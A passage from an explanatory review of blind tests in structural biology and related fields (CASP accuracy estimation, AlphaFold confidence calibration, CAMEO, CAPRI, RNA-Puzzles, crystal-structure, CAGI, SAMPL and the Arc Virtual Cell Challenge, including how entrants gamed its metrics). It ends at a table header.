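| QMODE1 | Accuracy of a complex's overall shape and of its interfaces | 13,640 models of 41 targets |
| QMODE2 | Which residues really belong to an interface, and how accurate their surroundings are | The same models |
| QMODE3 | The five best models of each target | Usually 8,040 per target, from MassiveFold |

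On the first task, few groups beat a simple method called consensus, which rates each model by its average similarity to all the others. Consensus works when most models are roughly right, because accurate models resemble each other while wrong ones tend to differ. It needs hundreds of models, which a biologist rarely has. MIEnsembles-Server avoided the need for these by generating its own reference models, and it ranked first for overall shape.

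For interfaces, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that consensus had a median loss of about 0.1 on the QS-score, which measures shared contacts between chains on a scale from 0 to 1. The best entrant, ModFOLDdock2, did slightly worse than consensus. For most targets, at least one group picked a nearly optimal model, but no single group did so reliably.

The second task showed the clearest improvement. For the leading groups, the average correlation between estimated and real local accuracy rose from 0.41 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2024 on one interface measure, and from 0.50 to 0.67 on lDDT calculated the same way in both rounds. The models and targets also changed, so better methods may explain only part of the improvement. AlphaFold3's own pLDDT, tested on 130 of its models, was about as good as the specialised methods, though weaker on measures of how the chains fit together.

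The third task is closest to what a researcher with a large computer does. Kryshtafovych and colleagues looked at the 24 single-protein targets whose MassiveFold models differed by more than 0.2 in lDDT. Choosing models by AlphaFold2's pLDDT gave a median loss of about 0.02, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods. In earlier rounds, too, independent methods found it hard to beat estimates made by the program that built the model.

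Fadini and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the same exercise. On their measure, most groups beat AlphaFold2's own scores for single proteins and for complexes of identical chains. They compared each group's five choices with the five models that were actually best and combined several structural scores, whereas the organisers looked at one choice and used lDDT alone. AlphaFold2's confidence score is trained to predict lDDT, so the organisers' test probably favoured it. SHORTLE was the most consistent entrant across all kinds of target. It compared each model's statistical properties with those of 6,000 high-quality PDB structures, without using deep learning.

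Both analyses were less encouraging for complexes of different proteins. AlphaFold2's ipTM and pTM did better than the groups, and the assessors saw much room for improvement. Across the whole task, the best choice any group made for a target ranked on average 147th among the MassiveFold models by TM-score, or 62nd by DockQ for complexes. These ranks make the choices look worse than they were, because many models of a target were almost the same. For one target, there was no good model to choose.

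### High confidence in wrong structures

*Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* (Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin, 2024) compares AlphaFold2's estimates of its own accuracy with the real scores from the 2022 round. For single chains, the correlation between the estimate (pLDDT) and the real score (lDDT) was 0.97. For complexes it fell to 0.67, and the largest overestimate was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. In that case the program was highly confident in a structure that was almost entirely wrong, with a real score of at most 0.26.

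The large overestimates were mostly for the worst complexes, where a user most needs a warning. An average can hide this. A test across all the models found pTM slightly low overall, but it was too high by as much as 0.65 for some poor complexes and too low by as much as 0.32 for some good ones. Part of the pLDDT gap arises because pLDDT covers only the central carbon atoms, while the researchers compared it with a score for all atoms. The researchers also develop competing estimators, though they reported that their own program could not improve on AlphaFold2's ranking of single chains.

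Another group at the 2022 round found that up to a third of models with a pTM above 0.8 had domains in the wrong orientation. In her conference slides, Fadini asked whether CASP17 should score the PAE table directly, because users need to know how far to trust the arrangement of domains. CASP's description of the 2026 categories does not mention scoring the table.

### Turning a score into a probability

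A confidence estimate is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the predictions given an 80 per cent chance of success turn out right. A score can rank predictions well without being calibrated, but researchers often read an ipTM of 0.8 as though it meant an 80 per cent chance of success.

Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, tested whether ipTM can be read as a probability by comparing it with DockQ, using the usual cutoffs of 0.23 for an acceptable interface, 0.49 for medium quality and 0.80 for high. A single ipTM score cannot be the probability of reaching each of the three cutoffs, because a model is always at least as likely to reach a lower cutoff as a higher one.

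The expected calibration error measures how far a system's stated probabilities are from its actual success rates. To calculate it with ten bins, evaluators sort the predictions by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that succeeded, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. For example, if 100 predictions have an average stated probability of 0.85 and 60 succeed, and another 100 average 0.35 and 30 succeed, the gaps are 0.25 and 0.05, so the error is 0.15.

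The researchers corrected the ipTM with isotonic regression, which uses models whose real quality is known to find the best-fitting curve from score to success rate that never goes down. If 40 in 100 models with an ipTM around 0.85 turn out to be high quality, the corrected figure is 0.40. The correction keeps the models in the same order, except that some may become tied. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each cutoff on 1,922 complexes, always testing it on complexes left out of the fit. They then applied the finished curves, unchanged, to 304 other complexes from the AlphaFold database whose structures had been determined in laboratories.

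| Interface quality | 1,922 complexes: raw ipTM | 1,922 complexes: corrected | 304 database complexes: raw ipTM | 304 database complexes: same correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| Medium | 0.196 | 0.009 | 0.092 | 0.163 |
| High | 0.443 | 0.012 | 0.309 | 0.081 |

The raw ipTM ranked the models well throughout, with an AUC of about 0.9 on the first set, but treating it as the probability of a high-quality interface gave an average error of 44 percentage points. The correction nearly removed this error on complexes like those used to fit it, but on the database complexes it increased the error at two of the three cutoffs.

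Fitting new curves to a few of the database complexes solved much of the problem. About 30 complexes were enough to improve on the raw score's calibration error at the two lower cutoffs, and fewer were enough at the highest. On a separate set of antibody complexes, using 50 models reduced the error at every cutoff. But models of the same complex tend to be right or wrong together, so that number is less impressive than it sounds, and the researchers say the number of different complexes matters more. These were not blind tests in CASP's sense, because the structures were already known.

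### What CASP17 added

In 2026 CASP stopped asking outside groups to estimate the accuracy of single-protein models, because the estimates from the programs that build the models had been consistently reliable. It still asked outside groups to assess interfaces between proteins. It also planned, for the first time, to score groups' estimates of the accuracy of their own models of nucleic acids and of proteins with drug-like ligands.

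For ligands, reliable confidence estimates could improve results even if no program gets better. In 2024, at least one group had an accurate pose for almost every target, but most methods, including AlphaFold3, failed on many of them. For L3164, a compound bound to autotaxin, AlphaFold3's pose was poor and another group's was much better. A chemist could run several programs and keep the best pose, but only if it can be identified from the confidence scores.

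The Nankai and Tianjin team's claim that it placed first in accuracy estimation is plausible, because 毛 and 杨 name Zheng Wei of Nankai as one of the team's leaders, and he was also a member of MIEnsembles-Server in 2024. But placing first does not show that the team's estimates were reliable.

Poor confidence estimates could also damage future programs. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that developers short of RNA data might train new programs on the most confident predictions of existing ones, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold2, though they note obvious risks. If an existing program assigned high confidence to a wrong fold, the new program would be trained on that error.

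### Predictions that nobody will check

A blind test of a system's confidence can justify trusting its predictions in cases that nobody will measure. If predictions given a 90 per cent chance of being right succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on hidden targets, a user can expect roughly 1,000 failures among 10,000 similar predictions and plan for them without knowing which will fail. Accuracy scores alone don't allow this, because they average over good and bad cases that the user can't tell apart.

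A confidence curve is reliable only for cases similar to those used to fit it, though. The 304 database complexes were all made of proteins known to bind each other. A researcher screening millions of pairs will include many that never meet in a cell, and a curve fitted only to real complexes would overstate the chance that a high-scoring pair is right. The predictions that most need a confidence estimate are also often for molecules whose structures laboratories cannot determine, so they never become targets.

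Checking a small random sample of the new cases gives a rough estimate of a system's success rate. If 24 of 30 predictions prove correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 95 per cent. Even if all 30 are correct, a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent remains possible. Thirty checks can reveal a confidence score that is off by 40 points, but not whether a system is safe to rely on when one failure in a hundred would be too many.

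## What changes when the test runs every week without human judges?

Estimating how often a method fails takes many test cases, and CASP adds only about a hundred targets every two years. CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn), run by CASP organiser Torsten Schwede's group, has tested prediction servers every week since 2012. It handles far more targets because software chooses them, sends them out and scores the results. Its original category, for single protein chains, collected 11,349 targets over 692 weeks before closing in April 2025.

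### From Saturday to Wednesday

The PDB releases new structures every Wednesday at midnight UTC. At 03:00 on the Saturday before, it publishes their sequences and the identity of any small molecules they contain. For the 93 hours in between, anyone can see the question but not the answer. CAMEO's *General Workflow* sets out how the system uses that time:

1. A program downloads the sequences and discards entries it can't handle, such as those with unidentified residues.
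2. It groups near-identical entries, so that servers don't get the same problem twice.
3. It searches the PDB for templates and grades each entry as easy, medium or hard. An entry is easy if one existing structure contains close relatives (at least 85 per cent identical) of all its chains, and no other chains. The program drops easy entries unless they include a ligand missing from those templates.
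4. It sends the rest to the registered servers, which email back up to five models each. Only a server's first model counts towards its average.
5. On Wednesday it downloads the structures and calculates the scores.

lDDT makes the last step practical because no one has to split proteins into evaluation units by hand. *Data to knowledge* credits lDDT and a similar measure, the CAD-score, with making automatic comparison possible.

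CAMEO accepts emails until 3 a.m. Central European time on Wednesday, one or two hours after the structures become public, depending on the season. The grace period presumably allows for slow servers and slow email, but a server could in theory use it to download the answer.

### EVA and LiveBench

Two earlier projects also tested servers automatically, but their targets' structures were already public. *LiveBench-1* (2001) used structures that the PDB had released between October 1999 and April 2000, choosing proteins that didn't resemble any solved before. EVA, which started in June 2000, downloaded the newest PDB structures every day and sent their sequences to the servers. A server that updated its template library quickly enough could have found the answer in the PDB. *EVA* (Eyrich, Martí-Renom and colleagues, 2001) reported that the project was already downloading sequences before their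 structures came out, so it was moving towards a blind test. CAMEO has used these advance sequences from the beginning.

Eyrich and colleagues argued that CASP measured how well experts could predict structures, often with skills or programs that users didn't have. EVA tested what a biologist would get from a public server. Of the first 3,665 protein chains it drew from the PDB's weekly releases, 85 per cent resembled a known structure and only 535 were new.

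EVA compared servers only on proteins that all of them had predicted, and treated differences smaller than the standard error as insignificant. With 16 proteins and a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the standard error is 10/√16, or 2.5 points. Requiring a shared set of proteins reduced the sample, and in secondary structure prediction only 127 chains were common to all the methods.

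### Reading one week's table

One of CAMEO's weekly tables from the single-chain category covers 11 targets. Five were easy, five medium and one hard. These labels had a different meaning in that category. According to Robin, Haas and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO)*, a target was easy if the public servers averaged an lDDT of at least 75 out of 100 on it, and hard if they averaged less than 50. Nine of the 25 entries are shown here:

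| Entry | Targets returned | Average lDDT on those | Average with missing targets as zero | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenComplex | 11 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 3 h 46 min |
| SAIS-Fold | 11 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 68 h 36 min |
| AlphaFold lookup, 90% match | 10 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 50 min |
| SWISS-MODEL | 11 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 6 min |
| IntFOLD7 | 11 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 46 h 29 min |
| IntFOLD6 | 11 | 60.2 | 60.2 | 29 h 39 min |
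| IntFOLD5 | 11 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 37 h 41 min |
| AlphaFold lookup, exact match | 5 | 88.3 | 40.1 | 48 min |
| Robetta | 0 | – | – | – |

The two lookups are baselines that search the public AlphaFold database for a stored prediction of the target and submit it. One uses only predictions for an identical sequence, and the other also uses predictions for a sequence that is 90 per cent identical.

The looser lookup found a prediction for ten of the eleven targets and averaged 85.4 on them. OpenComplex, the best server that week, averaged 81.1 on all eleven. The lookup's scores add up to 854 and OpenComplex's to 892, so the lookup had the higher average on its ten targets if OpenComplex scored more than 38 on the target that the lookup missed.

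A biologist could therefore have found a good model of almost every protein in that week's test in a free database, without running any program. Those predictions are still blind, because AlphaFold made them without seeing the measured structures, but their accuracy comes from AlphaFold. A server that scores in the low 80s on such targets has done no better than the database lookup. Matches were also common over a longer period. CAMEO's six-month table lists exact matches for 147 of 283 targets, with an average lDDT of 85.0.

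OpenComplex's two-point lead over SAIS-Fold means little. With eleven targets and a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap would have to be at least about 3 points to count under EVA's rule.

In one of CAMEO's weekly tables, 13 of the 25 entries returned nothing, including Robetta, a well-known server. In another, with ten targets, SAIS-Fold returned nothing and RoseTTAFold took more than 18 hours per target instead of less than two. A developer who checks the table every week will notice such a fault within days, whereas CASP would reveal it only if it happened during a season.

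### What each test can detect

| | CASP | CAMEO |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in 2020 | 84, by Robin and colleagues' count | 812 scored |
| Choice of targets | Organisers look for difficult ones | A program removes those with close templates |
| Time to predict | 72 hours for servers, usually weeks for expert groups | Under four days |
| Results | Months later | The same week |
| Judges | Independent assessors | A program |
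| Entrants | Expert groups and servers | Servers only |
| Main risk of leakage | The answer gets out during a long season | The answer was already in a preprint |

CAMEO has more targets than CASP, but most of them are easier. In 2020 the PDB released 3,158 protein structures for which a quick search found no close relative. Robin and colleagues repeated the search with a more sensitive program and found that only 506, or 16 per cent, had at least one chain with no template. That is close to the 15 per cent that EVA had found twenty years earlier using a different definition. Still, 506 in one year is several times as many targets as CASP gets in two.

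CASP can ask a laboratory to keep its structure secret, but CAMEO has no agreement with the laboratories, some of which will have described their structures in preprints months before the PDB releases them. An automatic server is unlikely to use preprints, and its developer has only four days to intervene, so early disclosure probably has little effect on the results. The short window also gives every server nearly the same set of known structures to work from.

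Continuous testing is good at detecting gradual progress. CAMEO encourages developers to keep old versions of a server running, which allows old and new versions to be compared on the same targets. In the table above, IntFOLD5 and IntFOLD6 scored almost the same on the 11 targets, and IntFOLD7 scored 16 points more. CASP, by contrast, has to infer progress from baselines and matched targets.

Developers also don't have to wait two years for a result. RaptorX, a server that used deep learning to predict which residues touch, entered CAMEO in September 2016. *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* reports that the server had received 41 hard targets by the end of October. The paper adds that CAMEO had only about 30 servers because many CASP entrants weren't fully automated and couldn't handle so many targets.

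In CAMEO, developers can test unfinished servers under a disguised name. In 2020 it had 25 of these development servers and 15 public ones. Developers must make a development server's whole dataset public before publishing its results, which prevents them from reporting only the good weeks.

A test limited to registered servers can miss the best methods. It would probably have missed AlphaFold2, which DeepMind entered in CASP as an expert group.

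A program also finds only the failures it was programmed to detect. CAMEO's current workflow does not penalise added chains or ligands, which leaves a loophole like the one CASP's assessors closed in 2024. CAMEO's older score for complexes penalised extra chains. The QS-score, which treats the prediction and the reference alike, would still penalise them, but CAMEO provides it only in its data downloads.

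Assessors can also question a reference structure, or find that a model has the right RNA helices but the wrong irregular base pairs. CAMEO would give that model a low score, but the score would not show the reason.

Some of EVA's developers proposed a similar division of work in *CAFASP3 in the Spotlight of EVA* (2003). The paper argued that automatic evaluation was good at getting the statistics right and discarding misleading rankings, and that using it for that job would free CASP to be a place for exchanging ideas.

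### After the single-chain category closed

CAMEO has responded to saturated scores mainly by changing what counts as a target. It now has one category, in which each target is a complete PDB entry with all its proteins, nucleic acids and ligands. Servers can choose which kinds of molecule they receive. CAMEO has also stopped testing predictions of contacts, ligand binding sites and model accuracy.

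An easy protein can still be a useful target if it comes with a new ligand. Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Single Chains* that the PDB added 23,629 entries over 76 weeks from January 2024, and that CAMEO selected 12,205 of them. More than half of those selected, 6,833, were easy proteins with new ligands.

In CAMEO's ligand results, AlphaFold3 did worse on targets less similar to its training data. This weakness had not shown up in CASP16, whose ligand targets were much less varied and came from only five proteins. AlphaFold3 placed about 40 per cent of CAMEO's drug-like ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured position, whereas in CASP16 it had placed about half of the ligands within 1 ångström.

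The traditional docking programs that CAMEO uses as baselines also did worse on less familiar cases, which had not happened in the *Runs N' Poses* study. There, the docking program received the protein in its measured shape. CAMEO's docking baselines use a predicted protein structure, which is probably less accurate when the binding pocket is unusual. So familiarity may affect how accurately the pocket's shape is predicted, as well as the ligand's position.

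This comparison has two weaknesses. DeepMind released AlphaFold3 in May 2024, so any predictions it made for targets from the first four months must have come after the structures were public, but it can't have learned the answers because its training data ended in 2021. CAMEO also ran AlphaFold3 with a single copy of every chain, because the PDB's advance notice doesn't include the number of copies. If a ligand sits between two copies of a protein, the input was therefore missing part of the binding site.

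The missing copies affected the results for protein complexes even more. The servers MultiFOLD and MultiFOLD2 beat AlphaFold3 on complexes of identical chains largely because they predict the number of copies of each chain. CAMEO publishes a second version of each score that ignores missing chains, so readers can tell a wrong number of copies from a wrong structure. CAMEO has tested servers on the number of copies since 2016, eight years before CASP began to.

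For antibodies, AlphaFold3 and MultiFOLD2 tied with a median lDDT of 0.81, but the lDDT of a complex mostly reflects distances within each chain, so it is a poor measure of whether the antibody was in the right place. CAMEO's separate interface score counts contacts between all chains, which would include the predictable contacts between an antibody's own chains that CASP's assessors left out.

There are also fewer usable comparisons than targets. Of 3,402 protein complexes, only 516 had predictions from all four methods that Robin and colleagues compared. CAMEO's labels also don't identify which targets are difficult for current programs. "Hard" now means that no template covers the whole complex, but AlphaFold3 can often predict a protein without a template. CAMEO runs AlphaFold3 on every target it can, so CAMEO's developers could use the results to identify difficult targets after each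 round, much as CASP's organisers did when choosing targets for 2026.

Getting developers to participate may be a bigger problem than difficulty. Since 2021, many have released their best methods as programs that users run themselves, because they can't afford to operate a public server. AlphaFold3's own server had no automatic way to submit targets. Robin and colleagues are considering running developers' programs themselves instead of sending targets to servers. *LAFA* describes a continuous benchmark that already does this for predictions of protein function, using containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Organisers with a container can keep testing an old version after its developers have moved on, but someone has to pay for the computing.

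## How have other fields hidden answers they already had?

CASP and CAMEO both depend on the delay between when a laboratory determines a structure and when it publishes it. Researchers in other fields have used similar delays to run blind tests, including tests of predictions about crystal packing and the effects of mutations. In one recent contest on how cells respond to genetic changes, the answers were kept secret, but entrants still found ways to score higher without predicting the biology any better.

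### CAPRI: how proteins dock

CAPRI, which began in 2001, hides less than CASP does. *Predictive and Experimental Approaches for Elucidating Protein–Protein Interactions and Quaternary Structures* describes the procedure. Laboratories share unpublished structures of protein complexes in confidence. Predictors receive the atomic coordinates of two proteins known to interact, work out how they fit together, and submit ten models. Assessors compare each model with the measured complex and grade it as incorrect, acceptable, medium or high quality. CAPRI holds about four rounds a year, with only a few targets in each.

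Predictors may also upload much larger sets of models, which CAPRI passes to separate groups called scorers. The scorers choose ten models from the pool and submit them as their own entry. This helps show whether the field failed on a target because nobody produced the right arrangement or because nobody recognised it.

Early results were poor. *CONS-COCOMAPS*, a paper on a tool for comparing docking models, lists the grades for several targets. For target 24, 296 of 300 models were incorrect and the other four were only acceptable. For target 25, which was the same complex, 32 of 300 were acceptable or better. The most recent evaluation, *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era* (Lensink, Raouraoua and colleagues, 2025), covers the period in which entrants adopted AlphaFold, but it has only 11 targets with 21 interfaces, most of them difficult.

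CAPRI's hidden answers are sometimes uncertain, because proteins in a crystal touch their neighbours whether or not they are partners in the cell. *Prediction of homoprotein and heteroprotein complexes by protein docking and template‐based modeling* reports that in CAPRI's first joint round with CASP, in 2014, entrants did much worse on targets where it was unclear how many copies really assemble. The entrants' models often gave useful clues to the right number.

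### RNA-Puzzles

The organisers of RNA-Puzzles withhold whole RNA structures and ask for three-dimensional models of them. In the second round, seven groups predicted three large RNAs with little or no resemblance to known ones, and the organisers used software to compare the models with the crystal structures once those were released. *RNA-Puzzles Round II* reports that the best models had roughly the right overall shape but few of the irregular base pairs. CASP's assessors found the same weakness in 2024.

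Some entrants had used chemical mapping, an experiment that shows which parts of an RNA are exposed. *RNA-Puzzles Round III* attributes much of the success on the next six puzzles to such data and to accurate prediction of the standard base pairs. A round that allows such experiments tests what a well-equipped laboratory could learn about an RNA rather than what a program can infer from the sequence alone.

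A group in this field can rank high and still make a large error. *trRosettaRNA* reports that the Yang group's automated entry came third of 16 groups on one puzzle with a root-mean-square deviation of 10.3 ångströms, and third of 15 on another with a deviation of 8.7 ångströms.

A solved puzzle also loses its value as a test once programs have trained on its answer. *Systematic benchmarking of deep-learning methods for tertiary RNA structure prediction* warns that many of its 36 puzzles may have been in the training data of the programs it compares, so the programs' scores could be too high.

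### Crystals of small molecules

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which keeps the main archive of small-molecule crystal structures, has run blind tests since 1999. Entrants receive a molecule's chemical formula and bonding and predict how its copies pack in a crystal. Many molecules can pack in several ways, called polymorphs, and two polymorphs of the same drug may dissolve at different rates.

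A prediction program generates plausible crystal packings and then ranks them by stability. For years the CCDC let each group submit three main predictions per molecule, so a group whose program ranked the right structure fourth failed just like a group that never found it. *Report on the sixth blind test of organic crystal structure prediction methods* calls the limit of three arbitrary. The sixth test let groups submit a ranked list of up to 100 structures, plus a second list with a different ranking.

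In the seventh test, the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) assessed generating candidate structures separately from ranking them. *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* was published in two parts, the first on generating structures for seven targets. In the ranking stage, the organisers gave every group the same sets of candidate structures, so a group with a weak generator could still show that it ranked well.

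In the ranking stage, the quantum-mechanical methods agreed that the laboratory crystal forms of target XXXII were more than 4 kilojoules per mole less stable than the best predicted one. The second part of *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* suggests that chemists have probably not yet observed the most stable form. If so, an assessor who marked the top-ranked structure wrong would have penalised a correct prediction. However, the methods share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

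### CAGI: the effects of genetic variants

In 2010, CASP's co-founder John Moult helped to start CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, with Steven Brenner of the University of California, Berkeley. Laboratories and clinics supply unpublished findings about people's genetic variants or about altered proteins. Entrants predict the effects, and independent assessors judge the predictions. The first five editions comprised 50 challenges. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* reports that entrants did best at recognising variants that cause disease, and less well on variants that alter gene regulation and on diseases that involve many genes.

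In one challenge, 15 teams predicted how 219 variants would affect the enzyme arylsulfatase A. Participants in a genetics and coding bootcamp used standard machine-learning tools and made the best submission (*Evaluation of enzyme activity predictions for variants of unknown significance*). The assessors also tested state-of-the-art deep learning and found that it did only slightly better than simpler techniques.

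For another challenge, on the cancer-related protein STK11, the laboratory repeated its measurements, which let the assessors estimate the noise ceiling. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* reports that the best entry and three of five public tools came close to that ceiling at separating damaging variants from harmless ones. But there were only 28 variants, too few to show precisely how close they came. For example, a correlation of 0.7 on 28 cases has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.85.

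The seventh edition, in December 2025, had far more data. An entrant's account, *Toward Advanced Quantitative Prediction of Missense Variant Effects*, lists four challenges, each with 8,867 to 19,138 variants. With 8,867 cases, the same interval would run from 0.69 to 0.71. But the variants came from only four proteins, and testing thousands of variants of one protein gives little information about other proteins.

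### SAMPL and D3R: binding and drug properties

SAMPL, the Statistical Assessment of Modeling of Proteins and Ligands, began as a project of Stanford University scientists and the software company OpenEye, according to *Quantum–mechanical property prediction of solvated drug molecules*. Entrants calculate measurable properties of molecules, and the organisers release the measurements after entries close. In the first challenges, entrants calculated the energy released or absorbed when a small molecule moves into water.

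Later ones used host–guest systems, in which a small ring- or cup-shaped molecule stands in for a protein and holds another molecule inside it. *Resolving the problem of trapped water in binding cavities* explains that these systems are appealing because they are small enough for simulations that need a lot of computing, and because they lack a protein's flexibility and uncertain charges.

The organisers have also changed a question to find out why entrants failed. In the fifth SAMPL, many entrants struggled to predict how compounds divide between water and the oily solvent cyclohexane. That division depends on how the uncharged molecule divides and on how much of the compound carries a charge. *Energy-entropy prediction of octanol–water logP of SAMPL7 N-acyl sulfonamide bioisosters* reports that the next SAMPL asked for the two quantities separately.

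By the eighth SAMPL, each participant could enter only one set of host–guest predictions for ranking, and had to cover every guest in a dataset (*An overview of the SAMPL8 host–guest binding challenge*). These rules stopped entrants from submitting many versions in the hope that one would win, and from skipping hard cases. Two of the organisers also made blind reference calculations, which they left out of the ranking.

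*The SAMPL9 host–guest blind challenge* (Amezcua, Setiadi and Mobley, 2024) reports that the best ranked method for one host had a typical error of 2.04 kilocalories per mole, which is about a 30-fold error in binding strength at room temperature. Simple docking, with an error of 1.70, was more accurate than nearly all the simulations, which took much more computation, but the simulations were better at putting the guests in order of binding strength. A chemist choosing which compound to make next would probably care more about the order.

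The Drug Design Data Resource (D3R) took over the harder problem of drug-like molecules bound to real proteins and ran a series of Grand Challenges on it. The fourth and last was in 2018 and 2019. Gilson, who had helped lead D3R, later assessed the ligand predictions in CASP16.

Blind tests of drug property predictions continue under the OpenADMET project. In one that ended in November 2026, entrants predicted how strongly 750 compounds block four enzymes that break down drugs. The company Inductive (2026) says it came first among more than 270 participants and credits a large private dataset pooled by drug companies. Such a result may depend more on access to data than on algorithms.

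### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched its first Virtual Cell Challenge in June 2025, with a top prize of $100,000. The aim was a program that could replace an experiment called Perturb-seq, in which researchers turn down one gene in each of many cells and count the RNA each cell makes from every other gene. Arc generated the data itself by turning down 300 genes across about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, according to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

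Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), an account by a company that finished 15th, gives the split. Entrants could train on 150 of the genes. Another 50 fed a live leaderboard, and the last 100 decided the final ranking. Entrants submitted simulated cells, each with values for about 18,000 genes, and software scored them on three measures:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between predicted and measured activity over all genes.
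- The differential expression score (DES) is the share of the genes that really changed that the prediction also marks as changed.
- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) tests whether the predicted effect of turning down gene A is closer to the measured effect of A than to those of other genes. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect set of predictions gives 1.

Arc rescaled each measure against a baseline that predicts the same average effect for every gene:

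rescaled score = (entry − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The Virtual Cell Challenge replaced any negative result with zero and averaged the results for its three metrics, MAE, DES and PDS. In *virtual cell challenge*, the entrant lcmchris gives the baselines as 0.027 for MAE (where a perfect score is 0), 0.106 for DES and 0.514 for PDS.

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on MAE, and Arc counted the resulting negative scores as zero, so entrants had nothing to lose by making their MAE even worse. *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, by nathanlapierre731428, who finished 38th, reports that the winner's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline's and the lowest in the top ten. By the formula above, the winner would otherwise have scored below −36 on that measure, which would have lowered its average by more than 12.

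### How entrants raised their scores

Once MAE no longer constrained them, entrants could raise their PDS by exaggerating their predictions. Suppose that turning down gene A raises the activity of some third gene by 1 unit, while turning down gene B raises it by 0.1. A prediction of 0.5 for A is closer to B's effect (0.4 away) than to A's (0.5 away), so PDS counts it as wrong. Multiplying that prediction by 20 gives an absurd value of 10, but 10 is closer to A's effect (9 away) than to B's (9.9 away), so PDS counts it as right.

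The team that came third, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), studied this on real data in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*. They took effects that other researchers had measured in leukaemia cells and used them as predictions for the stem cells. PDS was barely above 0.5. The score was close to 0.8 when they compared only the direction of the effects, meaning the pattern of genes going up and down. Multiplying all the predictions by a large number moves Arc's version of PDS towards a score based on direction, so Liu and colleagues deny that scaling is "hacking". They have a point, since the leukaemia data did contain real information about the stem cells, which PDS had mostly missed. But multiplying by a constant adds no biological knowledge, and an entrant who knew the trick could beat an equally good one who did not.

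The DES trick required much less biology. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, claudiachu99 describes how a team of classmates noticed that the genes most active in untreated cells were also the ones most often marked as changed, whichever gene Arc had turned down. Other entrants were already exploiting this, perhaps without knowing why it worked, by submitting untreated cells as raw counts and treated cells on a logarithmic scale. The mismatch made almost every gene look changed. Arc's software then kept only as many genes as had really changed, starting with the largest apparent changes, which belonged to the most active genes.

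Arc updated the software to reject mixed scales. The classmates then found that they could set the untreated cells to nearly zero and submit the average untreated cell as the prediction for every gene. Such an entry contains no information about what turning down any particular gene does. Final submissions had already begun, so they tested it only on the training data, where it scored 0.32 on DES and 10.2 out of 100 overall, compared with 5.8 for their best corrected leaderboard result.

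For comparison, nathanlapierre731428 split the real cells for each gene into two halves and scored one half against the other, getting a DES of only about 0.39. Many of the "changed" genes were barely active, and a stray molecule or two had produced a statistically significant difference. A full repeat of the experiment would have had twice as many cells and might have scored higher. Even so, an empty prediction scored uncomfortably close to what one half of the real data scored against the other.

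Arc's question also contained a clue, as CASP's did when it told entrants the number of chains. Arc disclosed how many cells it had measured for each hidden gene and how much RNA it had counted in them. Turning down an essential gene harms cells, so these numbers were a clue to the size of the effect. The classmates scored 5.8 by finding the training gene with the most similar numbers and copying its cells. The same entry had scored 9.4 until Arc corrected a coding error that made the PDS software ignore whether a gene went up or down.

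None of these methods required seeing the hidden measurements. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models, though its evidence is participants' posts in the contest's chat forum. Arc maintains that the leading teams still needed real biological signal to do well on DES, which is believable because the winners' methods drew on public Perturb-seq data. Turbine's team, which used a simple regression model, also thinks the measures were "not nearly as flawed as portrayed". The final ranking therefore probably reflected some biological skill, but the organisers' and entrants' reports leave little doubt that a score could rise without it.

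### What Arc changed

Arc thought it would be unfair to rewrite the scoring in the middle of the contest, so it added a second $100,000 award, the Generalist Prize. Only the 50 final entries with the highest scores under the original rules were eligible. Arc ranked them on each of seven measures and gave the prize to the team with the best average rank, Altos Labs. Ranks have no floor at zero, so a terrible MAE now lowered an entrant's standing.

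Arc Institute withheld all training data in its second contest, described in *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Entrants saw only untreated cells of six kinds and had to predict each kind's responses, with three kinds used for the leaderboard and three for the final. The final ranking combined six measures because, Arc explained, scoring on few measures "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology".

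The sequencing company Illumina (2026) announced in November that it had won Arc's virtual cell competition. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives its score as 0.4399, with the next six teams between 0.335 and 0.315. DeepTech reports no tricks like those of 2025, though entrants have had little time to write about their methods. Arc's own analysis, as summarised by DeepTech, suggests that the new scoring is still forgiving. On the leaderboard cells, Illumina's model predicted that turning down a typical gene would change about 500 others, but experiments usually found 22 to 44. When the same gene was turned down in different kinds of cell, the top models' predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the measured responses.

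Data closely related to the hidden answers was also public, since 298 of the 300 test genes already appeared in published experiments on two other kinds of cell. The leading teams started from the results of such experiments and adjusted them. David Burke, one of Arc's advisers, said that the models did not yet add much to what could be read directly from another cell's results.

### Comparing the designs

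| Test | Hidden answer | What entrants submit | Who judges | Answers in one test |
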